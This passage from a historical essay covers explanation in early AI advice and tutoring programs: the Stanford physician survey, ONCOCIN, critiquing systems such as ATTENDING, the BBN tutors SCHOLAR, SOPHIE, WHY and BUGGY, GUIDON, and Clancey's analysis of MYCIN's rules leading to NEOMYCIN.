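The ratings do not establish Teach and Shortliffe's conclusion that physicians would reject a program that "dogmatically offers advice", however accurate it was. Both statements about errors describe a program that *never* makes one, a standard no human consultant meets. Physicians did not rate a statement that a program should be right as often as a specialist, and they did not have to choose between a more accurate program and one that explained itself better. Their opinions about perfect diagnosis also varied widely, and the spread of the answers implies that at least about one physician in eight agreed that a program should never get a diagnosis wrong.

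More than half of the respondents had chosen to spend time hearing about such programs, so they may not represent physicians in general. This may matter less for what physicians demanded of the programs. Those who had registered for the course expected more good from the programs than the others did, but Teach and Shortliffe found no such differences between groups in their demands. Nearly half of all respondents also had no experience with computers. However, almost everyone had some connection with Stanford, the home of MYCIN, and most of the second group never replied. Teach and Shortliffe say in a footnote that they cannot generalise with certainty to the country's physicians, but in their recommendations they see "no reason to assume" that a national survey would come out very differently.

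About half of the people who took the course filled in the questionnaire again at the end. Physicians' average rating across the 15 statements rose from .44 to .72, and the order of importance did not change. Teach and Shortliffe take this as a sign that physicians were serious about their demands. But the respondents had just listened to 15 researchers describe their goals for these programs, and may have picked up some of those goals.

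A larger gap is that the questionnaire did not define "explain". A physician who agreed strongly might have wanted MYCIN's list of conditions, the medical reason behind a rule, a reference to a clinical study or a sentence to put in the patient's notes. The survey is decent evidence that physicians around Stanford liked the idea of a program that explained itself, but it gives little guidance on what the explanations should contain.

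### What physicians asked for in the clinic

Agreeing with a statement on a form takes much less time than using a program. Although MYCIN could explain its reasoning, its developers still expected physicians to reject it. According to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a consultation could last from 30 minutes to an hour when the computer was busy. Physicians also had to find a terminal and type in laboratory results that were already stored on other Stanford computers, and most were satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics. This also weakens the group's account of why the statistical programs had failed, since some of those programs may have been just as inconvenient.

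The group designed its next program, ONCOCIN, around such problems. It advised on chemotherapy for patients in experimental treatment plans, and from May 1981 physicians in Stanford's cancer clinic used it on a limited scale. The screen looked like the paper form that they already filled in at each visit, and a session took five to seven minutes. When the physician moved the cursor to a recommended dose, a brief justification appeared in a part of the screen set aside for explanations, without the physician having to type WHY.

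Most of the users' reported complaints and requests were about things other than explanations. Physicians disliked it when ONCOCIN interrupted them with extra questions, so the developers moved these to a later part of the form. Some asked whether the program could write the progress note for the visit. Once it could, physicians found it more attractive because they no longer had to dictate the note. In the survey, "little effort" had come ninth out of 15. These are the developers' recollections of one clinic, and since ONCOCIN always had explanations, we can't tell from them whether anyone would have missed the explanations. But they do suggest that convenience mattered more to physicians than the survey indicated.

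One complaint was about explanations that the physicians themselves had to give. If they changed a recommended dose, ONCOCIN prompted them to justify the change, even when they had only rounded the dose to suit a different pill size. The developers asked the cancer specialists on their team how much each drug's dose could vary without mattering, and had the program ignore changes within that range.

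### Programs that commented on the physician's plan

This complaint points to an awkward feature of programs like MYCIN and ONCOCIN, which produce a plan without asking about the one the physician often already has. Van der Lei (1991), in *Critiquing Based on Computer-Stored Medical Records*, calls this the consultation model and contrasts it with the critiquing model, in which the physician enters a proposed decision along with the facts about the patient, and the program either agrees or suggests alternatives.

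Perry Miller's ATTENDING did this for anaesthetics. The physician described the patient and the operation, then used menus to choose a plan for each stage, from sedation beforehand to keeping the patient asleep. Rennels and Miller give the example of a man with severe asthma who may also have lost fluid or blood. The physician proposes to put him to sleep with thiopental. ATTENDING responds with a paragraph warning that thiopental could tighten the airways in a patient with asthma and lower blood pressure in one who is short of fluid. It also mentions an alternative, ketamine, which widens the airways and supports blood pressure.

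ATTENDING stored the possible plans as networks. Each link in a network stood for an action, such as giving thiopental, and a complete path stood for a plan. Each link also listed the risks of its action for different kinds of patient. The program traced the physician's path, looked for other paths with fewer risks, and used rules about the particular circumstances to adjust this first rough comparison. It then assembled a commentary from stored words and sentence fragments.

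Critiquing suits several of the wishes in the survey. The physician proposes a plan first and makes the final choice, so the program is less likely to seem dogmatic. The program also has less to explain, because it can concentrate on where another plan might be safer. Miller (1983), in *Medical Plan-Analysis*, argued that programs of the older kind in effect tell a physician "how to practice medicine", and that critiquing had potential social, medical and legal advantages. Miller's group was trying out ATTENDING as a teaching aid for trainee anaesthetists, but it remained a research prototype, and these advantages had not been demonstrated.

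Critiquing does not remove the risk of persuading someone wrongly. The paragraph about the man with asthma lists two risks of thiopental and two advantages of ketamine, but no risk of ketamine. A physician who read only that might switch drugs without properly comparing them. The reader also needs to know the goals behind the program's advice, so VQ-ATTENDING, Miller's later program for patients on breathing machines, began by stating them. For a patient with dangerously low oxygen and raised pressure in the skull, the first priority was to get enough oxygen into the blood, and the second was to avoid the harm that too much oxygen can do. The program then questioned the physician's plan to leave the oxygen supply as it was and raise the air pressure in the lungs, because this might further raise the pressure in the skull. It suggested trying pure oxygen first. A physician who disagreed could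 see whether the disagreement was about the goals or about how to reach them.

At Stanford, Curt Langlotz adapted ONCOCIN along similar lines. His version compared the physician's treatment plan with the program's own and explained the reasons for any disagreement. The researchers intended it to give advice only when the physician asked.

Entering a plan is extra work, however, and van der Lei tried to avoid it. His program, HyperCritic, commented on how general practitioners treated high blood pressure, using only the computer records they already kept. But a record may show that a physician changed a drug without showing why. Van der Lei notes that a colleague who reviews a treatment has to reconstruct the intentions behind it, and HyperCritic likewise had to infer the physician's reasons before it could comment.

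## How did the first AI teaching programs explain?

ATTENDING and HyperCritic commented on the decisions of qualified physicians, whereas a teaching program has to respond to students, who often cannot judge the response. The best-known early teaching programs, SCHOLAR, SOPHIE, WHY and BUGGY, came largely from Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), the Massachusetts firm where Carbonell and Feurzeig worked.

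### A network of facts about South America

Carbonell's SCHOLAR reviewed what a student knew about the geography of South America. It stored its facts in a semantic network, in which each entry describes one thing through labelled links to other entries. The entry for Peru links to "country", the kind of thing Peru is, and to South America, which it is part of. Lima has its own entry, which links to "city", "capital" and Peru.

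In SCHOLAR's network, facts could contain other facts. In the entry that Carbonell and Collins (1974) print, Peru's location includes its neighbours, sorted by direction, with Brazil to the east and Chile to the south. Each level has an importance tag from 0 (most important) to 6, and a fact's total is its own tag plus the tags of the levels above it. Location has a tag of 0, the neighbours 1 and the eastern neighbour 1, so Brazil's total is 2. The southern neighbour has a tag of 2, so Chile's total is 3. When a student asked to hear something about Peru, SCHOLAR used these tags to pick a few important facts and kept the rest in case the student asked for more.

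SCHOLAR also used these links to write its own questions. From the link between Peru and Brazil, it could make a fill-in-the-blank, true-or-false or multiple-choice question. In one dialogue, SCHOLAR asks for Peru's eastern neighbour and the student answers Chile. The program replies that Chile is the southern neighbour and Brazil the eastern one. Unlike a branching lesson, SCHOLAR needed no prewritten reply to this mistake, because its network listed Chile as a neighbour in a different direction.

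### One question, link by link

Students could question SCHOLAR too. Collins, Warnock and colleagues (1975), in *Reasoning from Incomplete Knowledge*, explain how it searched for an answer when a student asked, for example, whether Recife is the capital of Uruguay. In simplified form, the part of the network that matters is this:

- Recife is a city and part of Brazil.
- Montevideo is a city, part of Uruguay and the capital of Uruguay.
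- Brazil and Uruguay are countries and parts of South America.

The search goes as follows.

1. The program finds that the capital of Uruguay is Montevideo, so it has to decide whether Recife and Montevideo could be the same place.
2. It follows the links for "is a kind of" upwards from both until the two chains meet, which they do at "city". If they had never met, the answer would have been no. It would also have been no if they had met through two kinds that the network marks as mutually exclusive, such as city and country.
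3. Two names for a city might refer to the same city, so the program looks for a property that tells them apart. The "part of" links lead from Recife to Brazil and from Montevideo to Uruguay.
4. The locations differ, so the answer is no. The program adds that Recife is in Brazil, not in Uruguay, and that the capital of Uruguay is Montevideo.

The student asked a yes-or-no question, and the program gave a reason along with the answer. The reason is faithful because the program prints the difference that determined the result of its search.

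SCHOLAR's explanations can still leave out an important assumption. When a student asks whether São Paulo is in Chile, the program answers that it is in Brazil. That rules out Chile only if São Paulo has no other location. The program assumes this because its network lists only one, but doesn't tell the student so. Collins and colleagues found people making the same assumption. One person, asked whether Philadelphia is in New Jersey, said no, because it is in Pennsylvania. But there is another Philadelphia in Mississippi, and there could be one in New Jersey.

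SCHOLAR was more careful about facts it lacked. When asked whether São Paulo is a port, it replied that it did not know, but that São Paulo is a city. A program with a complete catalogue of moon rocks can treat anything missing from the catalogue as false, but any store of geographical facts has gaps. People often reason further that, since they know of less important cities that are ports, they would probably have heard if São Paulo were one. The BBN group was working on adding such inferences to the program.

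SCHOLAR's main limitation was that it did not answer questions beginning with "how" or "why". Carbonell reported this in a 1971 article in Naval Research Reviews, and wrote that he knew of no program that handled such questions properly. SCHOLAR's network mostly recorded facts without their causes. Carbonell and Collins later sketched a remedy. If the network also recorded that climate depends on latitude and altitude, the program could use a place's latitude and altitude to explain its climate.

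### Who leads the conversation

Carbonell called SCHOLAR's conversations "mixed-initiative", meaning that the student and the program could each ask the other questions. In a session printed in Naval Research Reviews, the student gives the area of Brazil as 2,500,000 square miles. The program replies only that this is wrong and asks a question about Paraguay. SCHOLAR gives its figure of about 3,600,000 square miles only after the student ignores that question and asks for the area of Brazil. It then returns to its question about Paraguay.

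Students could ask fairly long questions in ordinary English, but they had to answer the program's questions with a number, a word or a list. Carbonell explained that the program could analyse a full sentence but would have had trouble deciding whether it was an acceptable answer.

MYCIN's consultations partly resembled mixed-initiative dialogue, since a physician could respond to a question with WHY to ask about the program's reasoning. But *Intelligent Computer-Aided Instruction*, a chapter of the MYCIN book, sharply contrasts such dialogue with MYCIN's, in which users could not volunteer information or direct the reasoning.

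### Testing a guess about a broken circuit

SCHOLAR could check a student's facts, but much of what people learn is how to work things out. *SOPHIE* (Brown and Burton, 1974) presented a program that taught students to find faults in an electronic circuit. The program simulated a faulty power supply, and the student took measurements and suggested causes. *Semantic Grammar* (Burton and Brown, 1977) calls such a program "reactive" because it provides the laboratory and also comments on the student's work there.

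To test a suggested cause, SOPHIE simulated that fault and compared the results with the student's measurements. For a much simpler example, suppose a 12-volt battery drives a current through resistor A (1,000 ohms) and then resistor B (2,000 ohms). When the circuit is working, the current is 4 milliamps and the voltage at the point between the resistors is 8 volts.

| Condition of the circuit | Voltage between A and B | Current |
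|---|---|---|
| Working | 8 volts | 4 milliamps |
| B broken, so that no current passes | 12 volts | 0 |
| A short-circuited, so that it has no resistance | 12 volts | 6 milliamps |

A student measures 12 volts between the resistors and suggests that B is broken. The simulation of that fault also gives 12 volts, so the suggestion is consistent with the evidence, but so is a short circuit across A. The student then measures a current of 6 milliamps. It would be 0 if B were broken, so the student has to give up the suggestion. The program's verdict depends on what the student has measured so far, as a good teacher's would. Brown and Burton also list "theory formation" among SOPHIE's abilities, meaning that it could itself propose faults to explain the measurements.

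This method checked hypotheses well and needed no list of expected wrong answers, but it explained little. The simulation shows that a broken B would give 0 milliamps, while the student measured 6. A teacher would add that a broken resistor cannot carry a current, so B must be intact. Most students can work that out themselves when there are only two resistors. But in a power supply, many parts affect one another, and a simulator has to solve the equations for the whole circuit together. It calculates the right voltages, but none of its steps matches a technician's reasoning, such as "this transistor is getting no current, so the fault must come before it".

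An engineer could read every equation in the simulation, so it was not a black box in Kulikowski's sense. But the order in which a computer solves equations is not an argument that a student could learn to follow at a workbench.

### Letting students ask in their own way

A program's ability to explain is of little use if it cannot interpret the user's question. MYCIN required complete questions, but according to Burton and Brown, students quickly start to talk to a clever program as they would to a person. They leave out whatever seems obvious from the last question, often without noticing, and are surprised or angry when the program cannot interpret the new one.

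Burton's solution was a "semantic grammar", which sorts phrases by what they mean in the subject, such as a measurement or a part of the circuit, rather than by grammatical types such as noun phrases. If a student asks for the voltage at one point and then types "What about the output?", the program can classify "the output" as a place to measure, then reuse the rest of the earlier question.

In an informal experiment, Burton and Brown asked four students to write down one particular question in as many ways as they could. Each student quickly produced one version and then had great difficulty thinking of another, yet three of the four first versions were different. The sample was very small, but the result suggests that asking people to rephrase is a poor remedy, and that a program should accept the words that come to them first. Burton and Brown also wanted the program to answer within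 two seconds, because a student who waits longer may forget part of the problem.

Burton and Brown were also concerned about questions with two meanings, such as "Was John believed to have been shot by Fred?" A plain "yes" could mean that Fred did the shooting or that Fred did the believing, and the user may never discover that the program took the question the other way. They recommend an answer that shows which meaning the program chose, as MYCIN did when it restated a WHY question. They report that programs with this kind of grammar could handle nearly every serious question students asked during a lesson.

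### An expert that showed its own work

Students who only have their guesses checked may never see how a skilled person chooses what to measure. The second version, SOPHIE II, therefore included an expert program that located a fault while the student watched and displayed a reason for each measurement. The designers had planned the measurements beforehand and attached comments to the plan. The comments made sense to students, but the reasoning in them came largely from the designers, as it did in Crowder's branching lessons.

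SOPHIE III was an attempt to draw explanations from the program's own reasoning. It worked out what a measurement implied about nearby parts of the circuit and recorded which parts it had assumed to be sound. In the circuit with two resistors, this kind of reasoning might go as follows. The battery supplies 12 volts, and the student has measured 12 volts on the far side of A, so there is no voltage across A. If A is sound, no current is flowing through it. But the student has measured 6 milliamps, all of which must pass through A, so A is faulty.

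This reasoning uses the same two measurements as the simulation, and a person could repeat it on another circuit. It also traces the fault to A directly, without trying one fault after another. But it stalls when no value can be worked out before the others, as in circuits where the output feeds back to the input. A simulator handles these circuits easily, so a program that reasons like a technician gives up some power to produce explanations that a technician can use.

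*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Training* describes SOPHIE III from the trainee's point of view. The program drew a circuit with a defective block, then demonstrated and explained its strategy for finding the block.

### Rainfall and subtraction

In WHY, Albert Stevens and Allan Collins took up the kind of question that SCHOLAR could not answer. The program taught the causes of heavy rainfall, mostly by asking students for explanations instead of giving them. If a student says that Oregon gets a lot of rain because it is near the ocean, a tutor of this kind can ask whether southern California, which is also near the ocean, gets as much. The student then has to find a further cause, such as the mountains that force moist air upwards, where it cools and its vapour condenses.

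The method can be stated as a production rule: IF the student treats one cause as enough to produce the result, THEN ask about a place that has the cause but not the result. The rule is about teaching, so it would work equally well for crops or earthquakes if the program had the facts. The question about California is there to make the student notice a gap, and it does not report the program's reasons for anything.

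BUGGY, by Brown and Burton, explained students' wrong answers. It treated errors in arithmetic as the correct results of a faulty procedure that the student followed consistently. For example, a pupil who works out 50 - 23 as 33 instead of 27 may be subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in every column, so that 0 and 3 give 3. Or the pupil may borrow correctly in general but believe that 0 minus any digit is that digit.

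A second problem can show which fault the pupil has. For 52 - 28, a pupil with the first fault gets 36, while a pupil with the second gets the correct answer, 24, because the top number contains no zero. Such an explanation can be tested because it predicts what the pupil will do next. If the pupil gives neither answer, the mistake may have been a slip, or the program's list may not include the real fault. *Intelligent Computer-Aided Instruction* traces much of the research on teaching programs to the assumption behind BUGGY that errors are not random but reflect misconceptions, which teaching should address directly.

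### Advising and teaching

By the end of the 1970s, researchers were calling such programs intelligent tutoring systems, meaning teaching programs that represent the subject, the student's knowledge and teaching methods separately. Sokolnicki's *Towards knowledge-based tutors* describes them as, among other things, an important by-product of expert systems. But SCHOLAR, a tutoring program, is older than MYCIN, an expert system, and the two kinds of program explain for different purposes.

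A medical advice program explains its reasoning so that the physician can judge its advice about the current patient. It has not failed if the physician needs the same help with a similar patient next week. The physician may still learn something from using it. When MYCIN asks whether the patient has burns, for instance, the question reminds the physician that burns matter, but MYCIN's developers came to regard this as "very passive instruction". A teaching program explains so that the student can later do without it, and a student who needs the same help next week has probably not learned much from the first explanation.

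This is why a tutor may have good reason to withhold an answer it could easily give. The tutor could tell the pupil who got 33 for 50 - 23 that the answer is 27 and show each step. Or it could ask the pupil to check the result by adding 23 to 33. The sum is 56, not 50, so the pupil learns that something is wrong and can use the same check next time without help. An adviser that answered a question about a drug dose in this way would be useless and possibly dangerous.

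If a tutor withholds help, a student who has no idea where to look may give up. The tutor therefore needs a student model, an estimate of what a particular student knows, to estimate who can manage the next step alone. *An investigation of computer coaching for informal learning activities* (Burton and Brown, 1979) discusses this problem for a coach that monitors a student playing an educational game. The coach has to infer the student's weaknesses from the moves, then decide what to say and when, so that its advice guides the student's discoveries. A weak move is ambiguous because the student may not know a better one or may have overlooked it.

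In the 1970s, researchers who asked how a program should teach often found that they first had to work out what the student knew. The program's model of the student's knowledge affected even small exchanges. For example, a student might tell GUIDON, the tutor built on MYCIN's rules, that they already knew some fact about the patient. As Clancey and colleagues explain, the tutor could then accept the remark, ask the student to prove it or save a detailed response for later, and the right choice depended partly on what the student could already have inferred from the conversation.

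## Why did MYCIN's explanations not work for students?

Clancey (1986), in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, recalls that SCHOLAR, a program that taught geography through dialogue, inspired Shortliffe to write MYCIN's conversational consultations. He also recalls that Shortliffe described the idea of a tutor based on MYCIN as early as 1974. The tutor looked easy to build because MYCIN's rules contained knowledge that medical students needed, and the program could already print them in English and answer WHY and HOW questions. Clancey's tutor, GUIDON, was running by early 1979 and taught diagnosis from MYCIN's roughly 450 rules without changing any of them.

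### A lesson built on a solved case

In a GUIDON session, the student acts as a consultant. Clancey explains in *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring* that the program gives the patient's age, sex, race and first laboratory reports. The student asks for whatever else might matter and then proposes which organisms are causing the infection. The printed sessions mostly concern meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord.

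MYCIN solves the case before the lesson begins and leaves GUIDON a tree of the goals and rules it pursued. One branch for a badly burned patient looks like this:

- Goal: which organisms should treatment cover?
  - Rule 578: if the patient has bacterial meningitis and serious burns, and the laboratory saw no organisms in the stained sample, *Pseudomonas* may be a cause (.5).
    - Burns: the student can ask for this fact.
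    - Goal: what type of infection is it?
      - Rules that use the white blood cell count and the findings in the spinal fluid.

GUIDON uses this tree to check whether a student's question is relevant to the current goal and to work out what MYCIN would conclude from the facts the student has so far. About 200 tutoring rules then determine how GUIDON responds. For example, if a medical rule lacks only one condition, and the student has to infer that condition rather than ask for it, one tutoring rule has GUIDON suggest working it out before returning to the medical rule. When a student working on the burned patient's case asked for help, GUIDON chose Rule 578 because the student had just asked about the burns, and suggested determining whether the infection was bacterial, fungal, viral or tuberculous.

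The tutoring rules do not mention any disease, so with about an hour's work Clancey could connect GUIDON to the rules of SACON, a program that advised engineers on how to analyse structures.

### Guessing which rules a student used

GUIDON models a student's knowledge as a subset of MYCIN's rules. Researchers call this an overlay model because it lays the student's knowledge over the expert's to show which parts it covers.

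Later in the session with the burned patient, the student proposes three organisms: *Diplococcus*, *Pseudomonas* and *Neisseria*. Three of MYCIN's rules could have led to *Pseudomonas*. One relies on the burns, another on the patient's low white blood cell count, and the third on the infection having begun in hospital. But the rules about the blood count and the hospital also point to *E. coli* and *Klebsiella*, which the student did not mention, so GUIDON infers that the student probably used the burns rule. On MYCIN's scale from -1 to 1, it raises its estimate that the student used that rule by .40 and lowers its estimates for the other two by .70 each. Clancey chose the .70 himself and thought its precise value did not matter.

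GUIDON bases its reply on this estimate. It accepts *Pseudomonas* because of the burns and *Diplococcus* because of the patient's age. The age also suggests *Neisseria*, but GUIDON asks whether that conclusion is supported by the fact that the patient caught the infection in hospital. The student says no, and GUIDON confirms that this is a good reason to rule *Neisseria* out. It then asks which facts point to the two organisms the student missed. The student asks for help and picks three facts from a list of five. Two are right, the low blood count and the infection having been caught in hospital. GUIDON points out that the third, the absence of any sign of tuberculosis, is only weak evidence against tuberculosis.

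However, the overlay model cannot represent a false belief. BUGGY could detect that a pupil was following a faulty procedure, whereas GUIDON could only record that a student seemed not to know one of MYCIN's rules. Clancey and colleagues add that a student may reach the right answer through concepts that MYCIN lacks, for instance by thinking of a patient as an infant when the rules mention only ages in years.

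### A good answer that GUIDON rejected

In another session, the student suggests *Neisseria* for a 34-year-old patient. When GUIDON asks for the evidence, the student gives the patient's age, and GUIDON replies that it is not evidence for *Neisseria*.

This surprised Clancey, because MYCIN's rule 507 suggests *Neisseria* for patients between 15 and 55. GUIDON had used the same rule with the burned patient. This time, MYCIN had not yet established the rule's other conditions, such as that the infection was bacterial, so the rule did not apply. Until it did, GUIDON would have told the student that any reason they gave was not enough.

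A human teacher would have seen that Rule 507 is mainly about age, and that its other conditions only describe the situation in which age matters. GUIDON could not identify the main condition from the rule, because all the conditions have the same form. It also could not assume that age is always the important one. Rule 535 suggests *Diplococcus* if the patient is over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition is there only to keep MYCIN from asking whether a child is an alcoholic, and nobody would think of *Diplococcus* on learning that a patient is 34.

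The student had also reasoned in a different order from MYCIN. The student suspected meningitis from a few early signs, then thought of a possible cause based on the patient's age. MYCIN would first have established that there was an infection, then that it was meningitis, and then that it was bacterial.

### The tetracycline rule

Clancey went through MYCIN's rules to find out what else a student would need, and published the results in 1983. The reprint, *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, describes the developers' surprise at how little MYCIN's explanations could do for a student. Clancey had been bothered for years by a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a patient under eight. (Some of his other papers give the age as seven.) In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he says he wrote an essay in April 1975, three months after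 joining the project, that asked why this rule was so hard to understand. He knew what all the words meant but not why the rule was correct.

The missing reasoning goes like this:

1. In a young child, tetracycline binds to the growing bones and teeth.
2. The deposit permanently discolours the teeth.
3. People do not want discoloured teeth.
4. So physicians should not give the drug to young children.

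MYCIN goes straight from the child's age to the last step. This doesn't harm its prescriptions, since the steps in between are the same for every young child. But a student who knows those steps can also tell when to break the rule. If an infection threatens a child's life and tetracycline is the only drug available, treating the infection matters more than preventing stained teeth. The rule alone doesn't show that the problem is cosmetic, so it looks like a medical prohibition.

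A justification could go on almost forever. One could ask how the drug binds to bone, and Clancey notes that the answer soon gets into the theory of chemical bonds. He suggests that people are satisfied when an explanation reaches something they already understand. Most reasons for withholding an antibiotic are unwanted effects on the body, such as nausea or diarrhoea. Discoloured teeth fit this pattern, so few people will ask why they are undesirable. The right place to stop therefore depends on what the listener already knows, which MYCIN could not estimate.

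### Four kinds of reason

Not every rule needs this much explanation. Clancey sorted the justifications for MYCIN's rules into four kinds:

- **Identification.** The rule recognises something by its properties. If an organism is a rod that has a negative gram stain and lives without oxygen, it may be *Bacteroides* (.6).
- **Cause.** The conditions and the conclusion are cause and effect, in either direction. The tetracycline rule is of this kind.
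- **World fact.** The rule relies on common knowledge, for example that a male patient is not pregnant.
- **Domain fact.** The rule follows from a medical definition. If a patient takes a drug by mouth and the gut absorbs it poorly, the patient has not received it "adequately", because that word means that enough of it reaches the body.

Stating the property, fact or definition behind a rule is usually enough to explain it, unless the rule is causal. A causal rule needs an account of what happens in the body, and the complete account is often unknown. Most of MYCIN's causal rules describe complications, where physicians know that one condition leads to another but not exactly how.

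Clancey wrote a small demonstration program for the 40 MYCIN rules used to diagnose the cause of bacterial meningitis. It related each rule to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site of infection, multiplies and produces symptoms. For the rule about alcoholism, it explained that alcoholics may breathe in secretions, which carry organisms from the mouth and throat to the lungs, and that an alcoholic is a "compromised host", a patient with weak defences. Readers still had to know that *Diplococcus* normally lives in the mouth and throat and that the blood can carry it from the lungs to the brain's membranes.

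### What Rule 543 leaves out

Clancey used another rule to show that a student needs to know more than why a rule is correct. Under Rule 543, if a patient has bacterial meningitis, the only evidence about its cause is circumstantial, and the patient is taking corticosteroids, then the cause may be *E. coli* (.4), *Klebsiella* (.2) or *Pseudomonas* (.1). He found three kinds of knowledge missing from this rule.

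The first is support, the justification for the rule. Steroids weaken the immune system, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection.

Structure is the way medical concepts are grouped. Taking steroids is one of several things that make a patient a compromised host, and the three bacteria are all gram-negative rods, which are unusual causes of meningitis. A student who knows these groups can learn a single pattern, that weak defences suggest unusual organisms, and apply it to steroids, a low white blood cell count and other conditions. MYCIN had separate rules for these conditions and did not record that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

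Strategy is the plan that leads a physician to think of the rule at the right moment. Here, the physician has a list of likely causes and looks for anything about the patient that would add less common ones. This strategy is not specific to steroids or meningitis, so a student can also use it on diseases that MYCIN never covered.

None of this appears when a user asks MYCIN about the rule. In a consultation that Clancey prints, the program asks whether the patient is a compromised host, and the user types WHY three times. MYCIN replies that a patient who is not a compromised host is definitely not immunosuppressed (does not have a weakened immune system), that a patient who is not immunosuppressed has definitely not received steroids, and that steroids would suggest the three bacteria. Each step accurately reports how MYCIN uses the answer. Medically, steroids matter because they weaken the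 patient's defences, but a student could easily conclude from these replies that weak defences matter because they are a clue to whether the patient takes steroids. MYCIN was using a general question to avoid asking several specific ones, and its explanations could not show this.

### "Why ask this first?"

Students also learn from the order in which an expert asks questions. In one consultation, MYCIN asks in turn about surgery, brain surgery, crowded living conditions, alcoholism, infection in hospital, inflammation of the throat, ear infection, removal of the spleen and burns. Alcoholism and a missing spleen both point to *Diplococcus*, but MYCIN asks three other questions between them.

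Clancey traced this order to the rules' numbers. When several rules could help to settle a goal, MYCIN tried them in numerical order, which reflected when each rule was entered. If a student asked why MYCIN considers alcoholism before steroids, the true answer would be that Rule 535 comes before Rule 543. Clancey (1982) calls this order "fixed, but completely arbitrary" in an earlier version of the article, *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*.

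The answer would be completely faithful to what the program did, but it would teach the student nothing about medicine. Worse, a student who assumed that an expert program must have a good reason for its order might try to copy that order.

Some of MYCIN's order was deliberate. The people who wrote its rules chose the order of the conditions within each rule, often for good reasons. They put "the infection is meningitis" before "the meningitis is bacterial" so that the program would go from general questions to specific ones, and age before alcoholism so that it would not ask whether a child was an alcoholic. When Clancey diagrammed the order in which MYCIN settled its main goals, he found a sensible plan that he thought could be useful to students. But the program stored deliberate and accidental order in the same way, as a sequence, and could not explain either.

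### A strategy written down

Davis had already given MYCIN metarules, which are rules about the use of other rules, to control the order in which it tried them. For a pelvic abscess, one metarule makes MYCIN try rules that mention Enterobacteriaceae before rules that mention gram-positive rods. The principle is to consider common causes first, but the metarule does not include it. A programmer would have to write another metarule for every disease with different common causes, and the student would have to guess the principle behind them.

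Clancey and Letsinger's *NEOMYCIN* presented a new version of MYCIN in 1981 that stated such principles directly. The new version kept the strategy for diagnosis in general metarules and the medical knowledge in a separate store, which grouped diseases and labelled the links between them. Under one metarule, the program pursues any unusual causes of a hypothesis. When the hypothesis is bacterial meningitis, the program finds gram-negative rods listed among the unusual causes in the medical store and investigates them. The same metarule would work for any disease with causes labelled in this way.

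Much of the strategy came from Tim Beckett, a Stanford physician known as a good teacher. Clancey and Letsinger recorded his lessons and noticed that his advice often contained no medical terms. He told students to ask a couple of general questions before "zeroing in", and to consider serious causes as well as common ones. Clancey, who was not a physician, found that even he could ask reasonable questions about a case once he knew the procedure. He knew to look for serious and common causes, although he did not know what they were.

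NEOMYCIN also had to cover more diseases. By the time a physician consulted MYCIN, someone had already suspected an infection and taken a sample. A student, however, has to learn when to suspect an infection. NEOMYCIN therefore started from complaints such as headache and fever and considered causes other than infection.

NEOMYCIN's explanations still moved up a chain of goals, as MYCIN's did, but the goals were now steps in a diagnosis. When NEOMYCIN asked whether a patient had had seizures, the user could find out that it was focusing on meningitis and testing that hypothesis. Diane Hasling, Clancey and Glenn Rennels, who wrote the explanation program, had it skip steps that merely applied a rule and mention those where the focus changed, such as from a list of possible diseases to one of them.

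| What a student might ask | MYCIN | NEOMYCIN |
|---|---|---|
| Why are you asking this? | Shows the rule that needs the answer and the goal it serves | Names the hypothesis and what the program is doing with it, such as testing it |
| Why consider this cause now? | No answer; often the order in which people entered the rules | A general principle, such as common causes before unusual ones |
| Why is the medical rule correct? | No answer | Text that the designers wrote and stored with the rule |

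As the last row suggests, NEOMYCIN addressed strategy and structure much more than support. This was deliberate, as Clancey called support explanations a "bottomless pit" but thought strategy was limited enough to write down in full. William Swartout, who published XPLAIN in the same year as Clancey's analysis, concentrated on the missing justifications.

The problem of order also came back at a higher level. NEOMYCIN had several metarules for choosing which fact to ask about next, and Clancey admits that the order of some of them was arbitrary because nobody had a theory of which should come first. If a student asked why the program had applied one of these before another, the true answer would again be that it came first in the list. Writing down a strategy lets a program explain more of its choices, which can help a student a lot, but some choices will always remain unexplained.

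### The same strategy for iron castings

If the strategy was separate from the medical knowledge, it should also work in other fields. Clancey's group removed the medical knowledge from NEOMYCIN and called what was left HERACLES. Clancey and Tim Thompson then used it to build CASTER, which diagnosed defects in iron castings. CASTER traced a cavity in the metal back to possible causes, such as a broken mould, and then to mistakes in the manufacturing process. This supports the claim that the strategy was general, although the same group built both programs and chose a problem that suited the strategy.

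The work also changed Clancey's view of what a diagnosis is. MYCIN's output was a list of organisms, and he complained in 1986 that hundreds of expert systems printed the name of a disorder without checking whether it accounted for all the patient's symptoms. He came to regard a diagnosis as an argument that connects every important finding to a cause, much as a proof in geometry connects a conclusion to what is given. His group planned a teaching program in which students would build such an argument as a diagram on the screen. If a symptom had no link to a cause, the students would see that they had more work to do.

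These papers describe programs and sample sessions but don't measure how much students learned. Clancey and Letsinger report that in early trials NEOMYCIN got results comparable to MYCIN's while asking fewer questions. Clancey also found that Beckett's best student followed the procedure Beckett taught, which shows that a person can learn it, but a strong student might have done well with another method. The case against MYCIN's explanations is better supported, because anyone who reads Rule 543 can see that the reason is missing, but the papers don't show whether supplying the reason produces better physicians.

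### When experts cannot say why

One could object, on Clancey's own evidence, that MYCIN's rules left out these steps because experts do not use them. When he asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, they very often could not, or they answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not describing steps they consciously took. If so, MYCIN may have been a fair model of an expert, and an explanation with the missing steps would describe reasoning that neither the program nor the physician had done.

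A student who asks why the rule is correct is asking about the drug. The account of tetracycline and growing bones answers that question, although it does not describe how a physician decided on a particular prescription. The answer can come from a textbook or another expert, and it is true even if the physician who supplied the rule had forgotten it or never learned it.

Experts also need the underlying reasons when a case does not fit their rules. Clancey's example is a form of meningitis caused by *Coccidioides*, a fungus found in California's San Joaquin Valley. Physicians normally suspected it in patients who had been to the valley, but people in the San Francisco Bay Area who had not been there began to fall ill because unusual winds had carried the fungus to them. A physician who knew how the disease spreads could explain these cases, which could not be explained using MYCIN's rules.

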